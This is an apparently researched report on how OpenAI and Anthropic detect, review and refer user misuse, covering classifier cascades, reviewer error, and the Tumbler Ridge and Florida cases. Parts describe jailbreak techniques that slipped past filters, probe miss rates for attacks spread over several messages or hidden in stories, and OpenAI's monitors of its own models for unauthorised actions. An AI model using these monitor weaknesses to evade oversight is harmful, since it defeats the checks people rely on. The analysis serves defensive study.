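OpenAI says that a flag for violence normally goes to a human reviewer next. It limits what reviewers can see about a user and has them work in secure systems under confidentiality rules. A reviewer can dismiss the flag, act on it, send it for a more detailed human review, or give it a lower priority. The last option suggests that reviewers work from a ranked list, though OpenAI does not describe one.

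A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and OpenAI may also try to stop the user from opening new ones. This makes it harder for a real offender to return, but one mistaken judgement can also cut an innocent person off completely unless an appeal succeeds.

Another drawback of an immediate ban is that the user writes nothing more, so the company cannot keep gathering evidence as in the earlier sequential example. The company has to decide whether to make a referral using the evidence it already has.

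Only a small share of cases reach the deeper investigation that can end in a referral. Investigators assess the overall risk against structured criteria that the company has not published, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. A referral requires an imminent and credible risk to others, but the user need not have mentioned a target, a method and a time. This flexibility probably helps investigators catch more real threats, since few people would type out a complete plan, but it also makes it easier to refer someone who was never going to act.

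OpenAI may also notify a parent if its systems and reviewers find signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to the parent's. It shares only what the parent needs to keep the child safe. Constantin reports that since July 2026, linked parents have also received an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence. If a flag is wrong, a message to a parent is probably less harmful than a police visit, so it may be justified at a lower probability that the flag is right.

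### Other responses to biological and cyber risk

When OpenAI's monitors flag an account for biological, chemical or cyber risk, the company says it may watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access to the most advanced capabilities, or suspend or ban it. It may also invite the user to apply for a trusted access program, which gives vetted researchers and security specialists more freedom.

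That invitation helps when intent is unclear. A security engineer and a criminal can ask identical questions, and reading more of their conversations may not reveal which is which. An application lets the engineer provide evidence, such as an employer and a verified identity, without a reviewer searching through private material. Applications would work less well for suspected violence, because no credential shows that someone is not planning an attack.

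Flags can also change how the model treats later requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra can refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. This makes statistical sense, because an ambiguous request is more likely to be harmful when earlier evidence suggests misuse. But a wrongly flagged user will get more refusals, and their later ambiguous requests may look like further evidence of misuse.

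Many people use OpenAI's models through another company's product. If that company attaches an identifier for each of its users, OpenAI can restrict one person without cutting off the whole product. OpenAI still calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that its systems may flag some valuable defensive work.

### What investigators look at

OpenAI's published investigations show how much evidence can lie outside a single conversation. In one case from February 2026, the users of a few accounts asked for information about people in the United States, the locations of federal buildings, and guidance on face-swapping software. OpenAI concluded that the users were probably in China because they wrote in simplified Chinese, were active mainly during mainland office hours, and used software that hides a user's location. They also wrote emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy,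 and investigators compared its website with the LinkedIn profiles of its supposed staff.

This kind of work is much more like taking a spectrum of a candidate source than glancing at an image. It takes skilled people and still leaves uncertainty. When OpenAI investigated scams, it relied mainly on what the scammers had typed and could not verify how much money they had taken.

The company must also keep old conversations to review them later. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes a 30-day retention period for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, meant to help catch new attacks and misuse spread over several requests, and to reduce false positives. More history can help clear a user who was wrongly flagged, but it also means the company holds more private material about everyone else.

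### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic's policy allows it to slow, suspend or end a user's access, and to block or modify the model's output, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a third-party copy with commentary. Appeals provide the best public evidence about mistakes in these decisions.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for the first half of 2026. There were 11.4 million bans in that period, or about 29 for every appeal, and roughly one appeal in nine succeeded. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic received 35,000 appeals and reversed about 1,000 bans, or about one for every 35 appeals.

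The higher success rate may mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, that it reviewed appeals more generously, or that more innocent people appealed. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 42,000 bans were wrong, or 0.4% of the total. If people who never appealed were wrongly banned at the same rate as those who did, about 1.2 million bans were wrong. The true number is probably well below that, because innocent users have more reason to appeal, but some of them will have given up or opened a new account instead of appealing.

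Neither number measures the precision of Anthropic's misuse flags. The total includes bans for breaking the terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported country, and the page does not separate these from bans for harmful use. It also omits the number of flags and the share that a person reviewed. If a person spent six minutes on each appeal, the appeals alone would require about 38 full-time staff. Anthropic does not say who handles appeals.

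### Deadlines for monitoring OpenAI's own models

OpenAI does publish deadlines for a related system, which monitors its own models, rather than users, for signs of unauthorised actions during training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that check every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces and pass possible problems to increasingly powerful automated investigators. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work, so even an automated first check can require substantial computing power.

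OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags concerning activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive.

Uncertainty is therefore enough to pause a training run, whereas a referral to the police needs positive evidence of a threat. This difference is reasonable because a pause wastes time and money, but the company can restart the run and no innocent person comes under suspicion. If the same rule applied to referrals, the police would be sent to a user's home whenever a reviewer was too busy to clear the flag.

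OpenAI also runs a version of this monitor on customers' use of Astra. If it pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review what the model did and decide whether it is safe to continue. The user is a good reviewer here because they know what they wanted the model to do, but someone else has to review a misuse flag because the user is the one suspected of misuse.

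Neither OpenAI's account of violence reviews nor *Path to Astra* gives a comparable deadline for reading a flag about a user, or the number of reviewers. *Path to Astra* mentions a rapid-response team that works around the clock, but that team handles newly discovered ways to get past the safeguards. Nobody outside the company can use the queue formula to estimate how long a real threat waits for review without knowing the number of flags, the number of reviewers and the minutes spent on each case.

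### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or more than two a day. The company disclosed the figure on 30 October and wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. According to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), the company did not say how many users or conversations were behind the referrals, which countries or agencies received them, how many arrests or charges followed, or how many referrals it made in any earlier quarter. To support its claim about violent plots, it linked to two news stories, about an arrest in Brazil and a cyberstalking case in Florida.

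We can't tell from the total alone whether OpenAI refers too many people or too few. If 100 of the 200 cases were real threats, the referrals had a precision of 50%, above the 33% threshold in the earlier example. If only 10 were real, precision was 5%, and the referrals would be justified only for someone who valued stopping an attack about ten times as highly as in that example. Precision also doesn't measure how many dangerous users the company failed to refer.

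A full count would record how many flags were raised, how many reached human review, deeper investigation and referral, and what happened after referral. It would show at which stage most false positives are ruled out and how much work each referral takes. Outcomes would still be hard to interpret. If the police visit someone and no attack follows, nobody can be sure the visit prevented one. An arrest doesn't prove the threat was real, and some real threats never lead to charges.

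OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no total for referrals about violence, though it does count child-safety reports. It also lists 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, including 28 emergency requests, but in those cases the authorities approached the company.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, so it could provide the missing numbers for the same referrals. The company says the report will include data, anonymized examples and an account of how OpenAI detects and investigates violence. But Rijo notes that OpenAI has not specified which measurements it will publish, and has not committed to giving the number of bans or a breakdown of referrals by country.

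### What IceCube publishes and what the companies publish

IceCube writes its notices for outsiders, but a misuse flag usually stays inside the company, so a reviewer may see a confidence score or a deadline that the public never sees. Companies also have a good reason to keep some details secret, because a published alert threshold, for example, might help someone planning an attack. OpenAI leaves information that could help attackers out of its public safeguards summary.

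This argument applies much less to aggregate figures, because an attacker would learn little from the average time a flag waits or the share of flags that reviewers dismiss. Some error rates may already be public in the reports that both companies publish under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires online services to report indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. Anthropic's report covers only certain features of Claude.ai.

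The table compares an IceCube notice with what the two companies disclose about misuse flags in their safety posts, system cards and transparency pages. The last column separates information a company probably has internally from information that may not exist.

| Information | IceCube notice | What the companies disclose | Does it exist internally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Signalness | No probability for individual flags | Probably in some form, since OpenAI uses risk thresholds for accounts and structured criteria in investigations |
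| Expected false-alarm rate | A yearly rate for alerts at least this strong | Some test results for blocking, but no rate for flags that go to a person | Yes for blocking, since Anthropic compares false positives between models; unknown for human review |
| Deadline | None, but the event time shows how much time has passed | None for flags about users; 30 minutes to clear a top-priority alert about OpenAI's own models | Unknown for flags about users |
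| Revision | A revision number | OpenAI describes further stages of review, but not how it records a changed assessment | Probably, because several people may work on one case |
| Retraction | A label that marks the alert as withdrawn | Anthropic counts bans overturned on appeal; OpenAI describes dismissals and appeals without counting them | Yes for flags and bans; unknown for a referral that the police have already received |

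## Experiments on automated screening and human reviewers

OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about what happens between a flag and a reviewer's decision, so the best evidence comes from experiments that test classifiers and people separately. Classifier experiments use prompts that researchers labelled in advance. This lets researchers count misses exactly, but the mix of prompts doesn't match real traffic. Experiments on people mostly use students, drivers or professionals from other fields. No published experiment seems to have tested people as they review live misuse flags.

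### Blocking attacks without refusing everyone

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained filters to stop Claude from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model used it to generate training examples. One filter checked the user's prompt, and another checked the reply as Claude wrote it.

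About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get past the prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000 on offer. None of their 113 reports showed it answering all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic.

An improved version of the filters, aimed only at chemical weapons, blocked 95% of 5,681 test attacks, which used techniques absent from its training data. Claude without the filters blocked 14%. On 5,000 random conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, but this figure is rough because it represents only 19 conversations. The filters also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

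### What a cheap first stage adds

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried to reduce the refusals and the amount of computation. They first replaced the two filters with one that reads the prompt and the reply together, because attackers had learned to make each look harmless alone, for example by having Claude call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". They then put a classifier that needs less computation in front of this filter, and later replaced that classifier with a probe, which reuses calculations the model has already made.

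Paid participants attacked each version. An attack counted as a serious breach if it got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version | Computing cost relative to the older filters | Serious breaches | Breaches per million attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompt and reply | 100% | 13 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 9 | 0.038% |
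| Cheaper classifier, then filter | 27.8% | 5 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then filter | 3.5% | 1 | 5 | 0.050% |

A simple calculation reproduces the roughly eightfold reduction in computing that Cunningham and colleagues report. Suppose that checking all traffic with the full filter takes 100 units. If a lighter classifier screens the traffic first, it takes about a third as much and passes on about 10% of exchanges, so the two stages together take 33 + 10 = 43 units. If the probe screens first instead, it takes almost no computing and passes on 5.5%, so the total is about 5.5 units, roughly an eighth of 43. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1% of that needed to run Claude Opus 4.

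The last version also shows how much a second stage can raise precision. The researchers ran it for a month on live traffic without letting it block anything. The probe passed 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which runs while the model is still writing. The second stage would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges, so it cleared about 99% of what it received. If one exchange in 100,000 were a real attack and the system caught them all, the probe's flags would have a precision of about 0.02%, and the final flags 2%.

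In the like-for-like comparison, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, though the version with the probe refused more often than the version before it. Anthropic also describes an 87% drop from the original system, but this is weaker evidence because it compares 0.05% with the 0.38 points in the earlier paper, which tested different classifiers on different traffic.

The breach counts are also small. Even if the newest version were as easy to break as the oldest, there would be about a 15% chance of one breach or none in its 198,000 attempts. Experts working outside the reward program found general ways past the version with the cheaper classifier, although this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

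Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 attack exchanges and found that the probe agreed less with a separate classifier than two separate classifiers agreed with each other. Averaging the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging two classifiers. These results support the earlier point about correlated errors and suggest a second stage should use a different kind of evidence from the first.

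### Where the filters still make mistakes

Google DeepMind tested similar probes for detecting cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that reads each prompt and decides whether it is an attack.

| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
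| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Attacks hidden in a story missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |

Gemini flagged harmless security questions 47 times as often as ordinary coding requests. The average false-positive rate can therefore be very low even when one group of innocent users, in this case computer security professionals, is flagged repeatedly. The difference was partly a choice Kramár and colleagues made when they set the probe's cut-off. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, but a false alarm on a security question as less than half as bad as one.

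Combining the probe with Gemini gave a lower overall error than using either alone. The probe decided the clear cases in both directions and sent Gemini only the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Gemini alone still had a lower error. Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to Gemini made the results worse. But the error bars overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

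A cascade can also miss real cases. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) tested one on chatbot replies that might harm users psychologically, for example by claiming to have emotions. The cascade sent 27% of items to a language model and had the highest precision, 86%, but running the language model on every item gave the highest recall, 78%.

Precision can also be much higher on a test set than in use. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well probes and language models detect conversations that could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of these and the best language model 55%. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the probe's precision was about 98%. If only one in 1,000 had been high-stakes, its precision would have been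 about 4%. The researchers had also removed ambiguous conversations, which a misuse reviewer would probably see most often. They concluded that such a probe should be used to trigger further analysis, not to act on users directly.

*SIR-Bench* (2026) tested a slower second stage in computer security, in which an AI agent investigates each alert. The agent examined 475 real alerts and 319 false ones. It kept 97.1% of the real alerts and rejected 73.4% of the false ones, raising precision from 60% to 84%. If only 1% of the alerts had been real, the same error rates would have raised precision from 1% to only 3.6%.

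The earlier example of waiting assumed a test that removed 90% of false alerts and no real ones. With this agent's error rates and h = 0, an hour's wait at p = 1% would save 0.73 and lose 0.69, so waiting would barely be worthwhile. If the agent took five minutes, the loss would fall to 0.32, mostly from the 2.9% of real alerts it rejects.

### Why people miss rare cases

A screening system's precision is the share of real cases among those it sends to a reviewer. Psychologists have studied what happens when that share is low, mostly by asking people to find a target in a picture. In the first such experiment, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

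*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before they reported one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to distinguish targets from other objects did not change significantly. Professional searchers, such as radiologists and baggage screeners, did not reliably differ from novices. The true shift is probably smaller, because the larger studies found smaller shifts and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

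The shift was larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which may teach people to expect nothing. Without feedback, people sorting items into categories can shift the opposite way and start to include borderline items in a category as it becomes rarer.

A misuse reviewer who dismisses a flag probably rarely learns whether the decision was right. The reviewer might therefore start treating milder conversations as threats, which would increase mistaken bans and referrals rather than misses. Nobody seems to have tested which way reviewers drift, and a company that assumed the wrong direction could make the problem worse.

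Attempts to reduce missed targets have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together. Only inserting short periods with many targets and feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered known targets through the task and told people afterwards whether they had found them. This reduced misses, but when there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often that kind appeared among the known targets. A misuse team that tested its reviewers only with invented school attacks might get no better at spotting a planned poisoning.

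Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. They studied 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of trials.

A flag already shows the reviewer which words in a conversation look suspicious, so findings about where people look in a picture search are unlikely to carry over. The change in how much evidence people require seems more relevant, since a reviewer also has to decide when an ambiguous message is worrying enough to act on.

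### What repeated false alarms do

Designers often set alarms to go off at the slightest irregularity because they fear a miss more than a false alarm. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, operators who experience many false alarms may respond more slowly or less often. Researchers call this the cry wolf effect.

In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received at least one false warning were slower to make way for an emergency vehicle than those who had received only true ones, and one false warning had as much effect as two. But the wider evidence on drivers is inconsistent. Participants in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* ignored the warnings whether or not the system was reliable, and some of the earlier studies it reviews found that the number of false alarms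 hardly changed how people responded.

A computer security experiment is more relevant to reviewers because they can check an alert, while a driver has to react within seconds and often cannot. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 participants recruited at a university each received 50 alarms about suspicious logins. In one group 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other 86%. The participants did not know these rates and got no feedback.

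| Median result | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms passed on for investigation | 83% | 86% |
| Precision of the alarms passed on | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Most of the fall in precision came from the smaller share of real alarms rather than from worse judgement. The second group saw only seven real alarms and 43 false ones, so its precision would have fallen to about 39% even if it had judged both kinds exactly as well as the first group. On average, both groups decided about three quarters of all alarms correctly. The experiment also found no significant change in detection, although with seven real alarms per person it could have missed a moderate one.

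The slowdown is the more convincing result. The average time per alarm rose from 15.6 to 21.4 seconds, perhaps because people who saw few real alarms took longer to learn what one looked like. In the earlier queue example, the same slowdown would reduce the reviewer's capacity from 10 flags an hour to about 7.3. With 9 flags arriving each hour, the queue would grow without limit.

Axelsson had suspected that people would stop taking a detector seriously once half its alarms were false. These participants kept working carefully when 86% were false, but each session lasted only about an hour. A reviewer who sees the same false alarms for months might behave differently.

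### When reviewers follow the machine's score

A machine's advice can lead people to act on a wrong warning, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The second error was much more common in a Microsoft trial.

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 professional security analysts each judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing (deceptive messages intended to steal information). One group worked without AI. Another saw the emails sorted by an AI agent, along with its verdicts and reasons, and a third saw the same order without knowing that an AI had chosen it. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two mistakes in each list, labelling one safe email malicious and one malicious email safe.

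| Email | Analysts' error | Without AI | With AI verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, and the AI called it safe | Called it malicious | 35% | 14% |
| Safe, but the AI called it malicious | Called it malicious | 48% | 54% |
| Malicious, but the AI called it safe | Missed it | 17% | 46% |

The analysts did not simply accept the AI's warnings, since the difference in the second row could easily be chance. They did accept its "safe" verdicts, and had some reason to, because Bono had told them that 95% of those verdicts were correct.

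Among the 20 emails that the AI called safe, trusting it prevented about four false alarms per analyst and caused 0.29 extra misses. This did more good than harm only if a miss is less than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. With the invented values used earlier, a miss is about 90 times as bad as an unnecessary reading but only twice as bad as a mistaken police visit. But if only one in 1,000 of the cleared emails were malicious, trusting the AI would do more good than harm as long as a miss was less than about 720 times as bad as a false alarm.

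Bono reports that analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute with the agent as without it. The calculation assumes that analysts never open the emails the agent classifies as safe, and that the agent makes no mistakes. With more malicious emails and a less accurate agent, analysts found 3.1 times as many. Most of this gain came from skipping the emails the agent had cleared, and only 13–22% came from its verdicts and explanations.

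Smaller trials suggest that the form of help matters. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), suggestions about which details of a security alert to examine raised accuracy from 65.4% to 86.5% and cut the time per alert from 187 to 142 seconds. A version that gave help iteratively did not improve accuracy. The reported percentages imply about 13 participants and four alerts each, so these results are tentative. In a field study, *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), an AI assistant gathered evidence and drafted reports for security analysts but left the decision to them. Experienced analysts chose whether to use it, so it is difficult to compare their work fairly with unaided work.

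The best evidence that a score can improve people's decisions comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial (N = 4,681) in which social workers decided which reported families to investigate. The workers could see a risk score from 1 to 20 for a randomly chosen group of families. Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the workers investigated about the same share of families. The workers also investigated Black children with low scores less often when they could see the scores, without a detectable increase in harm.

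This trial resembles misuse review more closely than a picture search does. The workers had only minutes per case and too few investigators, and a mistaken investigation intruded on an innocent family. The trial also measured what happened to the children afterwards, which most studies of reviewers cannot do. But about 30% of reports led to an investigation, so worrying cases were far more common than among chatbot users. The workers also discussed each case in teams of about five and had information the algorithm lacked. Grimon and Mills think the discussion and the extra information may both have been crucial. A lone reviewer who sees only the conversation the monitor has already scored would have neither.

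### How a better filter changes the reviewer's task

A filter that removes false alarms raises the share of real cases in the reviewer's list, so reviewers should miss fewer of them and decide faster. It also gives reviewers a good reason to trust the filter. The Microsoft trial suggests that this trust is most dangerous for low-scoring items, which reviewers may dismiss too easily or never see.

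One remedy is to hide the score until the reviewer has made an initial decision. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on a machine's advice if they have to decide before they see it. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, but they reduce it when checking them is much easier than doing the task alone. For example, a reviewer can quickly check a note that the user named a school and a date, but checking a note that the user "seems to intend harm" takes as much work as judging the conversation without it.

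Language models in the second stage may have the same weakness. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether models that look for security flaws in code rely too much on another program's reports that the code is safe. Cunningham and colleagues' system avoids this problem because its probe and classifier score each exchange separately, and a fixed formula combines the two scores. A company could also collect a human reviewer's first judgement separately and combine it with the automated scores using a fixed formula.

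Hiding scores doesn't help with cases that the filter has removed. Someone has to read a sample of them, preferably without knowing the filter's verdict, since Bono's unaided analysts caught 83% of the planted misses, compared with 54% for those who saw the verdicts. But a better filter leaves fewer real cases in that sample, and the reviewer is more likely to overlook a case when real ones are rare. If one cleared conversation in 100,000 were a real threat, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none 99% of the time. Sampling conversations that scored just below the cut-off would probably find more. Mixing in known cases, as Becker and colleagues did, would show how often the reviewer misses one.

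## Cases in which a flagged conversation was or was not reported

The cases below show how long flagged conversations took to reach someone who could act on them. OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem to publish timelines for such cases, so the dates come from a letter by an OpenAI executive, police and court records, and news reports.

### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, Canada, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before taking her own life. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police, according to Turki (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*.

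O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company handled the account in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 for breaking the rules, but did not refer her because it saw no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for referral at the time.

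O'Leary doesn't say when the user wrote the messages or when the system flagged them, so the delays from message to flag and from flag to reviewer are unknown. The ban came on an unspecified day in June, between 225 and 254 days before the attack.

OpenAI also had a system for detecting banned users who open new accounts, but it missed her second account. The company found it only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police.

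Wilkins (2026) writes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that the attacker relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the shooting. This could be consistent with O'Leary's letter if the planning took place on the second account, but the letter does not describe the conversations on either account.

### Whether a faster alert would have helped

Flagging the first account faster would almost certainly have made no difference. A monitor that took three months longer would still have flagged it more than four months before the attack. The reviewers had time to act but decided that the evidence did not meet the threshold for a referral.

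OpenAI did not connect the second account to a banned user until after the attack, which is a problem of recall rather than latency. Speed might still have mattered if she used the account in the weeks before the attack, because a prompt flag could have given reviewers newer and more alarming evidence.

The requirement that planning be imminent may have been a larger obstacle than any delay. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 40% chance that a user will attack someone within a year, with every week equally likely. The chance of an attack in the coming week is then less than 1%. Under the invented values used earlier, 40% is high enough to justify calling the police and 1% is far too low, so a reviewer who considers only the coming week will dismiss the case.

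Waiting to refer a user can be reasonable if the company keeps watching and can make the referral later, as in Wald's sequential test. But OpenAI had banned the account, which cut off its main source of further evidence, and it didn't detect the user's other account. Its threshold for referral suited a company that could still wait for more evidence.

A referral might not have prevented the attack either. The police would have received it about eight months before the attack, and nobody can know what they would have found or done. The threshold formula has to account for this uncertainty. If a police visit stops only one planned attack in four, the benefit of visiting a real attacker falls from 1,000 to 250, and the threshold for a visit rises from 33% to 67%.

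### The new referral criteria

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since adopted the more flexible referral criteria described earlier, with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. She wrote that under these criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today.

This supports the view that the threshold, rather than the speed of the alert, determined what happened. But it is weak evidence that the new criteria are better. O'Leary wrote the letter 16 days after the shooting, and knowing what the user went on to do can make the earlier messages look more alarming. A fairer test would mix the account with other banned accounts, hide the names, and give them to reviewers who don't know the outcomes. If the reviewers referred 20 accounts, including this one, and the other 19 users were harmless, the precision would be 5%, far below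 the 33% threshold used earlier.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with the experts "several months ago", which suggests that the revision of the referral criteria started before the shooting. She does not mention applying the new criteria to accounts that reviewers had already decided not to refer. A reviewer who reread recent cases might have found this one while there was still time to tell the police, although she does not say exactly when the new criteria took effect.

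OpenAI also promised to improve its detection of returning users, periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use, and set up direct contacts with the Canadian police. These contacts could shorten the delay between a referral and a police response, but they would not have helped in this case because OpenAI made no referral.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April 2026 for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, had previously said that OpenAI could have prevented the shooting. He called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Turki reports that the family of a seriously injured girl has sued the company for negligence.

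### The Florida arrest

At 5:10 a.m. on Saturday 26 September 2026, a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. At 1:07 a.m. the next day, she allegedly wrote that she had a new gun. These times come from the arrest report, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026). She also called the situation a "last chance" in the second message, according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026).

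According to investigators' arrest report, Anthropic's systems flagged the messages, which went to a human review team because of the severity of the statements, and the team reported them to law enforcement. Deputies detained the woman at home without incident. Constantin (2026) reports in *'You are never truly anonymous'* that court records list a felony charge filed on 30 September.

| Step | What is known about the delay |
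|---|---|
| Message to flag | Unknown, and either message could have triggered the flag |
| Flag to human review | Unknown |
| Human review to report, arrest and charge | Unknown separately |
| First message to charge | Less than five days |
| Second message to charge | Less than four days |

Anthropic has not publicly confirmed this sequence, so it rests on the investigators' account.

The 20 hours between the messages could have affected the decision. A reviewer who read the first message immediately would have seen only one violent statement, which might have been an expression of anger. A reviewer who read it the next day would also have seen the message about the gun, which deputies could investigate and which is a different kind of evidence from a repeated threat. Waiting would have given the reviewer more information, but it would also have left a real attacker another day to act.

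### What the arrest can prove

Sheriff Carmine Marceno said the woman told investigators that she uses AI like a "diary". This is not a full defence, and it comes from the head of the agency she allegedly threatened. The court appointed a public defender and scheduled her arraignment for 2 November. Her bond was $10,000, and she faces up to 15 years in prison. No plea or verdict seems to be public.

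The charge falls under Florida Statute 836.10, which covers written threats to kill or injure people. The law applies when someone sends a threat "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person," according to WINK News' *Felony or free speech* (2022). The offence, as quoted there, is making the threat, so even a conviction would not necessarily show that the woman intended to attack anyone, or that she would have done so if Anthropic had not reported the conversation.

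WINK News consulted three legal experts in 2022, and all three called the statute poorly written and said it lacked elements that protect constitutional rights. The Lee County Sheriff's Office had arrested more than 50 children under it since 2016. An arrest by this office under this law is therefore weak evidence of a planned shooting.

It is also debatable whether the law should treat a message to a chatbot like a letter to a person. The user may have expected only a machine to read the message, although Anthropic's reviewers could read it and did. If the possibility of review satisfies the statute, the company's monitoring helps make the message a crime.

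### Threats against Anthropic

Most of Anthropic's other known referrals involved threats against the company itself. Police records obtained by the San Francisco Standard, a local news site, cover at least nine reports that Anthropic made to the city's police in 2026 about threats to its staff. Five of these threats came through conversations with Claude or through customer support, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). In all five cases, Anthropic gave police identifying information about the users, even when its security staff doubted that the threat was credible.

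On 29 July, a user told Claude that they would take 20 pounds of explosives to Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters that afternoon. Claude replied with a suicide helpline and the emergency number. Anthropic filed a police report the next day. Its analyst told the police that the offices were closed for the week and that he did not consider the threat credible, since no attack had occurred.

A faster report could have mattered a great deal, because the message contained a deadline only hours away and a police response the next day would have been too late to prevent an explosion. The analyst's reasoning was sound by the time he spoke to the police, but it depended on information nobody could have had when the threat arrived. The closed offices were a better reason for doubt, because Anthropic knew about them in advance.

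In August, another user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), the user wrote this on a Friday afternoon and Anthropic told the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday, about 90 hours later, after a weekend and a full working day. Anthropic also banned the account, and a spokesperson described this as "our safeguards process working as intended."

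Whether 90 hours is too long depends on how quickly the benefit of a check fades. If the benefit falls to 37% in 24 hours, as in one of the earlier examples, the delay loses 98% of it. If the same fall takes 30 days, the delay loses only 12%. A man who says he has a rifle and names a target could act the same day, so it seems safer to assume the shorter time. But the employee who spoke to the police said he wasn't worried about his own safety and that the company wanted the incident documented, and a report made only for the record is less urgent.

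The user said he had been joking, and the police had not arrested or charged him by 4 September. But a few days after his messages, guards in the lobby at Anthropic stopped a man who said that someone would kill one of its executives, according to news reports that Brinsa cites. The company therefore had reason to take threats against its staff seriously, even if the user's was a joke.

### Eight days from a message to a police visit

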